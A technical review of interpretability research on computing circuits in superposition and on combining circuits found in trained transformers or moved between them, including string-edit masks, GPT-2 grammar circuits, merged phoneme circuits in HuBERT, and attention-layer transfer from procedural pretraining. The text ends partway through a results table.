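Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, try to use the rest of that space. Superposition means storing more signals than a vector has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap only slightly. They extend this from storing signals to running whole networks, and describe how one larger network could contain many small networks with MLPs and residual streams when only a few of the small networks are active on any one input. The larger network would need roughly as many parameters as the small networks have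 in total, multiplied by the number active at once and by a logarithmic factor.

Bushnaq and Mendel's construction has two sources of interference. The small networks use overlapping directions in the residual stream, so each one picks up part of what others have written. They also share neurons, so one network can switch on a neuron that another is using. The construction reduces this second problem by giving each small neuron several copies in the large network and averaging them.

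The error calculation for several layers turned out to be wrong, because the interference grew too fast from one layer to the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected construction in 2025, in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. It embeds $T$ small MLPs of width $d$ in one MLP of width $D$, without a residual stream. If at most $z$ of them are active at once, the number that fits is about

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{z^2}\,\frac{D^2}{d^2},$$

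ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of signals that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width, so the ability to store many signals says little about how many independent calculations the network can perform on them.

In the corrected construction, each small neuron has $S$ copies in the large network. For each neuron of a small circuit, two circuits share at most one copy, so an active circuit can change another circuit's reading by at most $1/S$ of its own signal. With activations written as columns, the large weight matrix is

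$$W = \sum_t E_t\, w_t\, U_t .$$

Here $w_t$ contains the weights of circuit $t$, $U_t$ averages the copies in the layer below, and $E_t$ spreads the result over the copies in the layer above. If every circuit had its own neurons, this sum would be the block-diagonal matrix again, apart from the copies.

### How the errors spread

The largest errors in this construction come from circuits that should be inactive. Their activations should be zero, but their weights remain in the matrix, so they process whatever reaches them. The interference spreads in two steps:

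1. An active circuit shares some neurons with inactive ones, so each inactive circuit receives an error of about $\sqrt{zd/D}$.
2. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights turn these errors into new ones, some of which reach the active circuits. There are many inactive circuits, so the small contributions add up.

Without any protection, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer. That factor is above 1 whenever there are too many circuits for separate blocks. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore require each small circuit to output exactly zero when its input is nearly zero. Neurons used only by inactive circuits then stay off, and most of the noise stops there. From layer 2 on, the error in an active circuit is about

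$$\epsilon_l \approx \sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,T}\;\frac{d}{D},$$

so its square should grow only in proportion to depth.

The construction also assumes that the circuits' weights are uncorrelated. Both this formula and the limit on $T$ apply to independent circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel suggest that small networks in superposition could also run in series, but according to the sequel, the limit on their number may not hold if some circuits use the results of others.

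### A test with 557 circuits

In *Rotations in Superposition*, Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the construction with weights they set by hand. Each small circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector five times by its own fixed angle if a second signal, $\alpha$, is 1, and should output zero if $\alpha$ is 0.

They added the condition because an ordinary rotation passes small errors on unchanged. Each circuit has four neurons, two for the vector and two for cleaning up $\alpha$ at every layer:

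$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\,2\alpha-0.5) - \max(0,\,2\alpha-1.5).$$

Any value up to 0.25 becomes 0, and any value between 0.75 and 1.25 becomes 1.

One network was 1,000 neurons wide and held 557 circuits, a little over twice the 250 that would fit in separate blocks. The limit formula gives $D^2/d^2 = 62{,}500$ circuits for $z=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even with 557 circuits, the errors were large. The vectors had length 1, so a circuit with an average error of 1 or more did no better than always guessing the mean. The average circuit did better than that for the first three rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active.

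Individual circuits failed sooner. All 557 beat the baseline for two rotations when one circuit was active, but for only one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation for some input.

For one active circuit, the formula above gives an error of about $\sqrt{4 \times 557}\times 4/1000$, or 0.19, after the fifth rotation, but the actual error was at least 1. The formula omits constant factors, but Linsefors and Bushnaq found that more careful predictions also underestimated the error in the later layers. Once the errors grow large enough to switch on neurons that should be off, those neurons let more noise through, which switches on others.

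One of the post's authors says in the comments that the theory works when $Td^2/D^2$ is below about 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, and separate blocks would fit exactly 250. If the threshold stayed the same at a width of 10,000, it would allow 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 in separate blocks. Superposition may therefore be useful mainly in networks much wider than this one.

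*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a different, noise-free construction that works for one active circuit at a time. That covers a model that either copies or reverses, as long as a switch turns the other circuit off. However, the networks in *Circuits in Superposition* and its sequel contain no attention heads, so these results don't show how many routing circuits could share a set of heads. Linsefors and Bushnaq mention softmax and layer normalization as possible ways to suppress noise but haven't investigated them.

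It is also unclear how close trained models come to these limits. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq describes very early results on GPT-2 small in which the number of independent pieces rarely exceeded the number of neurons in a layer. He and Linsefors suspect that models instead reuse general circuits where the data allow it. For example, a model could use the same neurons for every prompt it completes with "Paris".

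### Training models to contain known circuits

Hand-built models are useful for checking the arithmetic, but their weights look quite different from those of trained models. A compromise is to choose the circuit first, then train a transformer to implement it. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers made this way for testing methods that search for circuits.

The training assigns each step of a known program to a component of the transformer and uses three losses. One rewards correct answers. The others depend on swapping a component's output between runs, as in activation patching:

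- If the component has a step assigned to it, the transformer should give the same answer as the program does after the same swap.
- If the component has no step assigned to it, the swap should leave the answer unchanged.

An earlier method used only the first kind of swap, so unassigned components could still take part in the calculation. *InterpBench* reports that the stricter method made transformers correctly follow circuits compiled by Tracr, while the earlier method failed to. But each of its models contains only one algorithmic circuit, so researchers can't use them to test whether a search method can separate two circuits that share components.

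A small follow-up project tried to train several circuits into one transformer. It used four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more left brackets than right ones, removing letters that repeat the one before, and removing letters that appeared anywhere earlier. A token at the start specified the task. The circuits had to share MLPs but not attention heads.

Bai and colleagues add the widths of the two circuits when they join them. This project instead used the largest width that any of the separate models needed, so the circuits had to share the residual stream too. It also joined the programs rather than the weights. The transformer started from random weights and learned all its tasks together, so the project doesn't show what happens when someone combines two trained models.

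Much of the difficulty was in defining the joint task. A swap could change the task token without changing the rest of the input, so the bracket-matching program might receive the letter "c", which isn't in its vocabulary. The author replaced such tokens with random brackets. The task with longer sequences would also have had more influence on the loss, so the author made all sequences the same length.

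The training also needed changes. *InterpBench* updated the weights separately for each of the three losses because a single update with their sum worked less well. The author found the same with the optimizer's default settings, but shortening one of the optimizer's running averages, so that earlier steps had less influence, made the single update work.

The author also worried that unassigned components might compensate for one another, since the original method swapped only one at a time. The new version swapped each unassigned component with 50% probability at every step, so that the model could not rely on any of them being intact.

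These changes took up most of the available time. The author released the trained models but hadn't yet checked whether individual neurons in the shared MLPs served more than one task, so the circuits might still use separate neurons, much as in a block-diagonal model. The author next planned to train sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into simpler features, and see whether they recovered the known steps. If they didn't, the author notes, either the autoencoders or the training method could be at fault.

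## Combining circuits found inside one model

Two circuits from the same trained model are in one way easier to combine than circuits built separately, because they already use the same residual stream and don't need a translation matrix. But training didn't give them separate blocks, so they may share neurons, and each may depend on what the rest of the model writes to the stream. The simplest way to combine them is to keep every component in either circuit and ablate the rest. Mondorf and colleagues tried this on a model that edits strings.

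### Ten string edits in one model

Their model has a six-layer encoder, a six-layer decoder and about 58 million parameters. Each input names an operation and gives one or two strings. Six of the ten operations take a single string:

| Operation | Output for A B C D | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | 100% |
| echo | A B C D D | 99.9% |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D | 94.3% |
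| reverse | D C B A | 98.9% |
| swap | D B C A | 99.6% |
| shift | B C D A | 99.2% |

The other four take two strings. Append and prepend join them in opposite orders, and the model gets 83% to 85% right. Remove_first and remove_second delete one of them, and the model gets at least 97% right.

The training data contained about 83,000 examples covering all ten operations and combinations of them, such as reversing a repeated string. So the model could already do every task on which Mondorf and colleagues later tested its circuits.

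### Learning a mask

For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues generated 20,000 examples that used only that operation. They froze the model's weights and searched for a mask over the individual numbers that its attention and feed-forward modules write. Like Friedman and colleagues' method for learning programs, continuous sparsification starts with soft choices and hardens them during training. It gives each number $z_i$ a learned score $s_i$ and replaces it with the mixture

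$$\sigma(\beta s_i)\,z_i + \big(1-\sigma(\beta s_i)\big)\,\tilde z_i, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\tilde z_i$ is the ablation value. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i).$$

As in Huang and colleagues' pruning, the first term penalizes differences from the full model's predictions and the second penalizes size. $\beta$ grows during training, which pushes the weight on each normal value toward 0 or 1. With $s_i = 0.05$, that weight rises from 0.51 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.99995 at $\beta = 200$. With $s_i = -0.05$, it falls from 0.49 to 0.00005. At the end, the circuit consists of all the numbers with a positive score.

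The size of the circuit depends on $\lambda$. For copying, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ gives a circuit that keeps 13.3% of the numbers and has a faithfulness of 0.943, on a scale where 1 means its output distribution is identical to the full model's. At $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the circuit keeps 29.8% and has a faithfulness of 0.999.

Circuit sizes are harder to compare between operations because Mondorf and colleagues used $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ for the six operations on one string and $10^{-5}$ for the four on two strings. Lowering $\lambda$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ enlarged the circuit for repeat from 19.9% to 32.4% of the numbers. The largest circuit, for prepend, keeps 39%. They suggest that more complex operations use more of the model, but the change in $\lambda$ may account for much of the difference in size.

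Mondorf and colleagues also tested the search on models with known circuits. They wrote RASP programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap on strings of length four and compiled them with Tracr. For copy, reverse and swap, the search recovered every neuron in the compiled circuit. The compiled echo program was only 42% accurate, and the search found a circuit that reproduced its output, including its mistakes. These results show that the search can find a circuit when each variable has its own dimensions, but not how well it separates functions that share neurons in a trained model.

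### What the circuits share

Each of the six one-string circuits has a faithfulness above 0.94 on its own operation. Mondorf and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other operations. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap, even though it kept copying the string, because the two operations produce many of the same letters. Swapping A B C D E gives E B C D A, for example, which matches a copy in three of the five positions. Where the two answers differ, the circuit scored 0.01.

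The ablation values help explain this. They are averages over examples that all contain the word "copy", so they may already specify the operation. Under zero ablation, the one-string circuits were less faithful, and the pattern of which circuits could do which other tasks disappeared.

Mondorf and colleagues also measured how many neurons the circuits share, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Most pairs had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. For reverse, swap and shift it was between 0.36 and 0.42, and about 60% of the neurons in the smaller circuit of each pair were also in the larger one.

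Some overlap is expected by chance. Two random masks that each keep a share $p$ of the neurons have an expected IoU of about $p/(2-p)$, or 0.11 when $p$ is 0.2. Chance overlap is higher here because the circuits aren't spread evenly over the model. In the decoder, they keep far more of the cross-attention, which reads the encoder's output, than of the self-attention or the feed-forward blocks. If two random masks each keep 40% of the neurons in the same half of the model and none in the other half, their expected IoU is about 0.25, which is typical of the pairs here. The overlap of reverse, swap and shift is higher, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

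The overlap between these three circuits still doesn't show that they share a function. They overlap the most, yet they do worse on one another's tasks than some circuits that overlap less. The evidence for a shared copying part is better. The copy circuit is the smallest and lies largely inside the others, some of which can also copy. The repeat circuit copies with 90% accuracy and the echo circuit with 83%. But the copy circuit can't repeat a string, although repeating is just copying twice.

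### The union of two masks

The union of two masks keeps every neuron that belongs to either circuit. If each circuit keeps 20% of the neurons and their IoU is 0.25, the union keeps $0.4/1.25$, or 32%. The neurons outside the union need ablation values, and Mondorf and colleagues take them from the circuit they name first. For example, repeat + reverse uses the averages for repeat, so it isn't the same as reverse + repeat.

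These are some of the accuracies, counting an answer as correct only if the whole string is right:

| Union | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| repeat + reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap + reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap + reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap + repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
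| swap + repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse + echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

Some unions do a task that neither circuit can do alone. Others lose a task that one of the circuits could do, and the unions in the last two rows lose it almost completely. This loss can't happen when two circuits have separate blocks and nothing outside those blocks connects them. Here, the search found the repeat circuit with every neuron outside it held constant. In the union, some of those neurons vary with the input, and the others are held at a different constant value than before.

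The averages seem to matter a lot. In all three unions, the circuit that supplied them lost less accuracy than the other circuit. In swap + repeat, accuracy on swap fell from 94% to 84%, while accuracy on repeat fell from 86% to zero. In reverse + echo, reverse fell from 96% to 80% and echo from 93% to 6%. In shift + echo, shift fell from 95% to 56% and echo from 93% to 46%. We would expect this pattern if the averages help specify the operation, though three unions are limited evidence.

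### New ability or old one

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that combined circuits can represent new functional capabilities. Echoing is new to the two circuits, but the full model already echoed strings with 99.9% accuracy. The union uses the same weights as the full model and restores more of its normal activity than either circuit does alone; restoring all of it would give the full model. Its 78% score on echo therefore shows that this subset of the model can echo, but not whether repeating and reversing contribute to that ability.

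The union of the repeat and reverse circuits may be a real combination that uses an ability from each. To echo A B C D, the model has to continue after the first D instead of stopping, and write D again. The repeat circuit can continue after the end of the string, and the reverse circuit can fetch the last letter first. But the union may instead contain enough of the model's own echo circuit to perform the task. Mondorf and colleagues suggest something similar, that the union shifts the first circuit's activations towards a state from which the model can perform the new task.

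Size alone doesn't explain the results. The swap + repeat union contains every neuron in the repeat circuit plus others, yet it can't repeat a single string correctly. Adding neurons can evidently hurt as well as help, so another mask of the same size might not echo as well as repeat + reverse.

Mondorf and colleagues tested different random seeds and values of $\lambda$, but they report no random masks of equal size. Several simple comparisons would help:

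| Change to the repeat + reverse union | If accuracy on echo stays near 78% |
|---|---|
| Replace the neurons that reverse adds with random ones from the same modules | the reverse circuit has no special role |
| Take the averages from reverse instead of repeat | the result doesn't depend on which circuit supplies them |
| Remove the neurons that belong only to the echo circuit, if any are present | the union doesn't need them |
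| Keep the repeat mask and take the averages from echo | the constants are enough to change the operation |

The last change leaves out the reverse circuit's neurons altogether, so it would test most directly whether the union's live neurons matter.

Swapping, reversing and shifting a two-letter string all give the same answer, and swapping and reversing also give the same answer on three letters. The datasets also contain nested uses of one operation, and reversing or swapping a string twice leaves it unchanged. Measuring accuracy separately by string length and nesting would show whether a union can perform an operation in general or only in these easy cases.

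None of the reported tests requires both operations in sequence. The input "reverse repeat A B" would, because the correct answer is B A B A and neither operation's circuit produces that answer alone. Even success would be ambiguous, since the model's training data included such combinations. The best test would use a combination that the full model gets wrong.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a task that does need two steps, with problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They report that the union of two circuits, one for addition and subtraction and one for multiplication and division, approximates the circuit for the two-step task. Using this union to guide fine-tuning improved performance. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the improvement doesn't show that the original circuits could solve these problems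 together.

### Unions of standalone circuits in GPT-2

Combining circuits without using averages avoids one of these difficulties. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) replaced everything outside the circuit with zero, because averages can preserve information about the task. On the sentences about Mary and John, the averaged signals had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the normal ones, compared with 0.60 for random replacements.

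Yu and colleagues' method, DiscoGP, learns one mask over the weights and another over the connections that run from a head, an MLP or the input to a later component or the output. The loss rewards a circuit that gives the same answers as the full model, has few weights and connections, and, when removed, reduces the rest of the model's accuracy to about chance. They call the result a sheaf, meaning a circuit that can work on its own. In GPT-2 small, their circuit for the Mary and John task chose the right name 100% of the time with 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the connections. Without it, the rest of the model chose the right name 49% of the time.

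They then combined circuits for six grammar tasks in which the model chooses between two words, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". Each circuit had five partners:

| Task | Circuit alone | In unions with the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun | 99.0% | 91.3% to 94.0% |
| Number of a pronoun | 100% | 80.3% to 98.0% |
| Determiner and noun | 94.7% | 92.3% to 99.7% |
| Determiner and irregular noun | 95.3% | 90.5% to 100% |
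| Determiner and noun with an adjective | 96.0% | 90.3% to 94.4% |
| Determiner and irregular noun with an adjective | 95.7% | 91.2% to 94.9% |

One union raised accuracy on irregular nouns from 95.3% to 100% but lowered accuracy on pronoun number from 100% to 80.3%. Most other losses were small. The grammar circuits therefore kept much more of their accuracy when combined than the string-edit circuits did. However, the grammar tests are easier, because a random choice between two words is right half the time, while a string-edit circuit has to get every letter right.

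Yu and colleagues scored each union only on the tasks of its two circuits, so the results don't show whether combining circuits produces new abilities. They call their work the first successful composition of circuits outside toy models, and incorrectly describe the string-edit experiments by Mondorf and colleagues as limited to synthetic models made with Tracr. Mondorf and colleagues used Tracr only to check their search method, and their unions come from a trained transformer.

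### Merging 39 phoneme circuits

The unions described so far each join two circuits. *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) merged many more. It used DiscoGP to find 39 circuits in HuBERT, a 12-layer speech transformer, with one circuit for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects whether a recorded syllable contains its phoneme. The recordings come from 20 speakers, and each syllable has one consonant and one vowel in either order, such as "ba" or "ab".

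Wei and colleagues combine detectors by giving each phoneme a threshold and choosing the phoneme whose score exceeds its threshold by the most. A plain union of two vowel circuits did much worse at this than the same two circuits run separately.

One is density domination. Some circuits keep 2% to 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, so the union behaves mostly like the denser circuit. To correct for this, Wei and colleagues scale the weights. If $d_i$ is the share of a given matrix that circuit $i$ keeps, its scale factor for that matrix is

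$$\sigma_i = \frac{(d_1 d_2 \cdots d_N)^{1/N}}{d_i},$$

limited to the range from 0.05 to 5. For two circuits that keep 2% and 18%, the geometric mean is 6%, so the factors are 3 and 1/3.

The other reason is interference, which occurs when a weight that one circuit needs harms another. Scaling can't fix this, so Wei and colleagues merge the circuits one piece at a time, from the input to the output. Each of the 193 pieces is a weight matrix, a bias vector or the set of connections into one component. For each piece, they try replacing the circuits' separate masks with their union. They keep the union only if every circuit's detection score (F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms) stays within 0.02 of its original value. Otherwise the circuits keep their own masks for that piece.

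### The order of merging

Merging 15 vowels one after another means testing a growing group at every step, so each piece takes $2+3+\cdots+15 = 119$ circuit evaluations. Merging them in pairs, then pairs into fours and so on, takes only 59. CircuitTree stores the result as a binary tree, which records the pieces that each group shares. If two vowels share a piece but a larger group can't, the two still share it.

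| System | Accuracy on 15 vowels |
|---|---|
| Circuits without merging | 82.3% |
| Merged one after another | 77.9% |
| Merged in a balanced tree | 81.8% |
| Most similar circuits merged first | 82.2% |
| Full HuBERT model | 86.4% |

The balanced tree loses only half a percentage point, which is good evidence that the test at each step prevents most of the damage a plain union would do. However, merging reduced the share of weights in use only from 1.13% to 1.10%.

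For whole syllables, Wei and colleagues built one tree for vowels and another for consonants. A separate circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The two trees supply the phonemes, and a template puts them in order. This system transcribed 64.8% of the syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the phoneme circuits shared no components.

As Wei and colleagues note, none of the 39 circuits can transcribe syllables alone, but the unmerged circuits can do it together when the same code combines their outputs. The code compares the scores, picks a vowel and a consonant, and fills in the template. The new ability comes from this code, and merging the circuits preserves it with a small loss in performance.

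Merging also does not produce a single network that detects all the phonemes at once. Of the 193 pieces, 30.3% are common to all the phonemes, and 99.5% are shared at least in part. For the pieces not common to all, a phoneme still has its own masks or those of a smaller group, and it also has its own scale factors. The compute calculation counts one run of the model for each circuit in a group, so the circuits apparently still run one at a time, whereas two circuits joined in separate blocks run together in a single pass.

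### Reusing heads for another task

These studies combine circuits after training. A model may also learn during training to use the same parts for several tasks, as the small models trained on many functions did. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found this in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small.

They compared the Mary and John task with one about colored objects. A prompt in the second task might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's color. The tasks look different, but the circuits follow similar steps:

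| Step | Mary and John | Colored objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | John | pencil |
| Pass on a signal | inhibition heads steer attention away from John | other heads direct attention to the pencil's color |
| Copy a word to the output | Mary | blue |

The two circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one, or 78%. Random sets of the same sizes would share only about two of the model's 384 heads. Most of the heads that detect repetition and copy the answer are the same in both circuits, and the main difference is in the middle step.

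Using the circuit for colors, the model always answers with one of the three colors in the question, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads are active in this task too, but spread their signal over all the colors instead of just the wrong ones. They adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit work more like the one for names. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the circuit for names.

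This is stronger evidence of recombination than the echo result, because the unaltered model couldn't do the task reliably. It shows that the later heads can use the inhibition signal in a task where they normally don't receive a good one. But the model doesn't produce the right signal by itself. Merullo and colleagues supplied it through what they call "ideal" interventions, so they repaired the circuit from outside rather than building a new one from existing parts.

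### More than one circuit for a task

The unions and overlaps above depend on the assumption that a search finds the one circuit for a task, or at least a circuit close to it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in GPT-2 small. They found one circuit with DiscoGP, then ran the search again with a penalty for every connection the new circuit shared with the first.

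For the Mary and John task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name 100% of the time with everything else set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

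These overlaps are lower than some that Yu and colleagues found between circuits for different tasks, which shared 15% to 21% of their connections. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with little in common. Even so, two circuits with a low overlap don't necessarily do different things.

The two name circuits also show that a circuit can work alone but fail alongside other parts of the model. Removing either one left the rest of the model with about 46% accuracy, roughly chance. But the two circuits share so little that removing the first leaves 93% of the second in place. Either the missing 7% is essential, or other parts of the model interfere with what remains. Something similar may have happened to the repeat circuit when Mondorf and colleagues combined it with the swap circuit.

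Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why there are many circuits. Suppose that ten connections each add 1 to the margin between the right and the wrong name, and that a margin above 3 is enough. Any four of the ten then make a working circuit, which gives 210 circuits, and some pairs of circuits share no connections. Real connections don't contribute equally or independently, but Chen and colleagues prove a similar result when contributions approximately add up. The number of possible subsets of connections grows so fast with model size that many of them produce almost the same output.

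### A circuit with three connections

Across 20 runs with the overlap penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every name circuit. Those 11 were enough for more than 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then searched among them and found a chain of three connections with an accuracy of 86.7%. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of one head in a late layer, and from that head to the output.

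This circuit probably uses a shortcut. No connection reaches the head's queries or keys, so it must attend to all visible positions equally. Wang and colleagues, who described the original name circuit, found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logits of the names they read. If this head does the same, it lowers John's logit twice and Mary's once, so the model prefers Mary simply because her name occurs less often in the sentence. The score depends only on the model's preference for Mary over John, so it doesn't distinguish this shortcut from the full model's more elaborate mechanism.

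Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The connections can't matter only as a chain, because removing one already breaks the chain. At least some of them must also affect accuracy through other paths.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no indispensable core for this task, but their evidence is mixed. No single connection is necessary. But when they banned all three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It succeeded only when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names and found a separate circuit for each. All 20 circuits also share 11 connections, far more than chance would produce, since each circuit kept only about 3% of the connections.

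### Stable masks and unique circuits

Mondorf and colleagues found the same mask for prepend in five runs with different random seeds. Their method starts every mask from the same values, and the seed changes only details such as the order of the examples, so the identical masks show only that the search is stable. Another mask might also work, and the model could have more than one circuit for prepend.

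The choice of loss may also contribute to the stability. Chen and colleagues compared two losses using another search method, Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of name circuits had an IoU of 0.34 when circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every word, and 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name. Mondorf and colleagues used the stricter kind of loss, which makes sense for studying how the model works because it rules out circuits that get the answer right but differ from the model in other ways. For building a new model from old parts, any circuit that gives the right answers might be enough.

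If the string-edit model also has many possible circuits for each operation, the echo result is harder to interpret. Mondorf and colleagues found one echo circuit, but another might lie almost entirely inside the union of the repeat and reverse circuits. Removing the known echo neurons from the union wouldn't rule this out. Comparing the union with many random masks of the same size would at least show how often a working echo circuit turns up by chance, and searching only the union's neurons could show which of them are enough to echo a string.

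## Attention layers from one model with MLPs from another

The circuits in the previous section shared an encoding because they came from the same trained model, an advantage that parts of separately trained models don't have. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined the attention layers of one small transformer with the MLPs of another. They then trained the combined network further, so their experiment tests whether it is a good starting point for training, not whether it works as soon as it is assembled.

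A longer version of the paper, *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), adds reversal, several other procedures and more controls.

### Pretraining on simple procedures

The transformers have two layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 16 numbers. Each one first learns a single procedure from generated data:

| Procedure | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying | 1 2 3 gives 1 2 3 |
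| Removing duplicates | 1 2 2 gives 1 2 |
| Stack | 1 2 3 P gives 2 1, because P removes the last item added |
| Nested brackets | ( [ { } ] ), with 4, 8 or 16 kinds of bracket |
| Shuffled brackets | ( [ ) ], where brackets close but needn't nest |
| Cellular automaton | a row of zeros and ones gives the next row |

The automaton follows Rule 110, in which the next value of each cell depends on the cell and its two neighbors.

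Shinnick and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on one of four tasks:

- **Recall.** The input has 30 pairs of a marker and a value, followed by one of the markers. The model has to give the value that goes with it.
- **Addition.** The model adds two five-digit numbers.
- **Reversed addition.** The model adds two ten-digit numbers written with the last digit first, so it can carry in the order in which it writes.
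- **Sorting.** The model sorts ten numbers between 0 and 99.

Fine-tuning changes every weight and uses 10,000 batches of 1,000 examples. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs and count individual tokens.

Recall is essentially what an induction head does. Models that start from random weights reach only 11.3% after 10,000 steps. Some pretrained models of the same size reach 99%, so the architecture is large enough, but training from a random start doesn't find the solution in that time. Friedman and colleagues had similar trouble with reversal programs, and the main difficulty was learning where to attend.

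### Moving only part of a model

To find out which part of a pretrained model helps, Shinnick and colleagues transferred either the whole model, only its attention layers or only its MLPs. In the partial transfers, everything else started at random. These are the results for recall, with the rows for reversing and for merging two lists taken from Jiang and colleagues:

| Pretraining | Whole model | Attention only | MLPs only |
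|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Reversing | 33.3% | 98.6% | 7.3% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Merging two lists without duplicates | 9.8% | 11.7% | 8.2% |
| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Automaton | 10.5% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

Transferring only the attention layers from a model pretrained on copying gives 99.0% on recall, compared with 18.8% for transferring the whole model. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the attention layers contain something useful for recall, while the MLPs contain something specific to copying that doesn't transfer.

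The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is strong, but the second half is less certain because the two transfers also differ in their embeddings. In the attention-only transfer, each token starts with its own random vector. In the whole-model transfer, every token starts with the same vector, the average of the pretrained embeddings, so the model can't tell tokens apart until training separates them. This may slow learning regardless of what the MLPs contain. Training can still succeed from this start, since the whole model pretrained on four kinds of bracket reaches 98.3%. Transferring both the attention layers and the MLPs, but using random embeddings, would show how much of the difference comes from the MLPs.

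In the designs discussed earlier, copying and reversal can both use a head that stores each token's predecessor, and recall can use one too. The attention layers might contribute this head, which would explain why those from the copying and reversal models are equally useful. This doesn't explain why the attention layers from the model that merges two lists are no better than random ones, or why those from the bracket model help only when combined with the rest of that model.

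Attention layers that help with one task can hurt another. On reversed addition, a random start gives 76.4%, while starting with the attention layers from copying and reversing gives 45.2% and 44.6%, respectively.

The best part to transfer also depends on the later task. Jiang and colleagues found that in larger models, the attention layers were more useful for learning Java code and the MLPs for learning English text. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that attention layers pretrained on brackets or reversal did at least as well as the whole model at predicting a molecular property. For another kind of pretraining, neither the attention layers nor the MLPs were enough alone.

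### Noise and shuffling

Pretraining might help only by giving the weights a better scale, since transformers are sensitive to the scale of their starting weights. To test this, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. In a separate test, they added increasingly strong random noise to the weights.

For each task, they used the transfer that had worked best, which was the stack model's attention layers for recall and a whole bracket model for each of the other tasks.

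| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 98.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 98.7% |
| With 0.01 noise | 98.6% | 77.6% | 74.0% | 96.0% |
| With 0.05 noise | 50.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 71.9% |
| With 0.10 noise | 32.9% | 56.4% | 83.6% | 37.9% |
| Shuffled | 17.2% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 94.2% |
| Random | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |

For recall and addition, shuffling the weights removes nearly all the improvement over a random start, so their arrangement matters. For sorting, the shuffled weights keep about 70% of the improvement, so much of it may come from the size of the weights.

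The results for reversed addition are inconclusive. As noise increases, accuracy falls, rises and then falls again, and its standard deviation across runs is 16 to 24 points in every row except the first. Shinnick and colleagues' claim that more noise consistently lowers performance doesn't hold for this task.

Jiang and colleagues tested another simple explanation, that pretraining just makes attention more concentrated. They measured concentration by the entropy of each head's attention weights, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. After pretraining on the stack task and fine-tuning on recall, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8, roughly that of a head attending equally to two positions. The other three had an entropy of about 3.0, equivalent to attending equally to about 20 positions.

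Transferring only the three heads with the most concentrated attention worked about as well as transferring all of them, while the three with the least concentrated attention gave little benefit. Jiang and colleagues then trained models from scratch with a penalty that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8. These models did much worse on recall than those with transferred heads, so it matters which positions the heads attend to.

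### One combined network

For the recombination, Shinnick and colleagues took the attention layers from the model that removes duplicates and the MLPs from the automaton model. They fine-tuned this network separately on each task. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over ten runs:

| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
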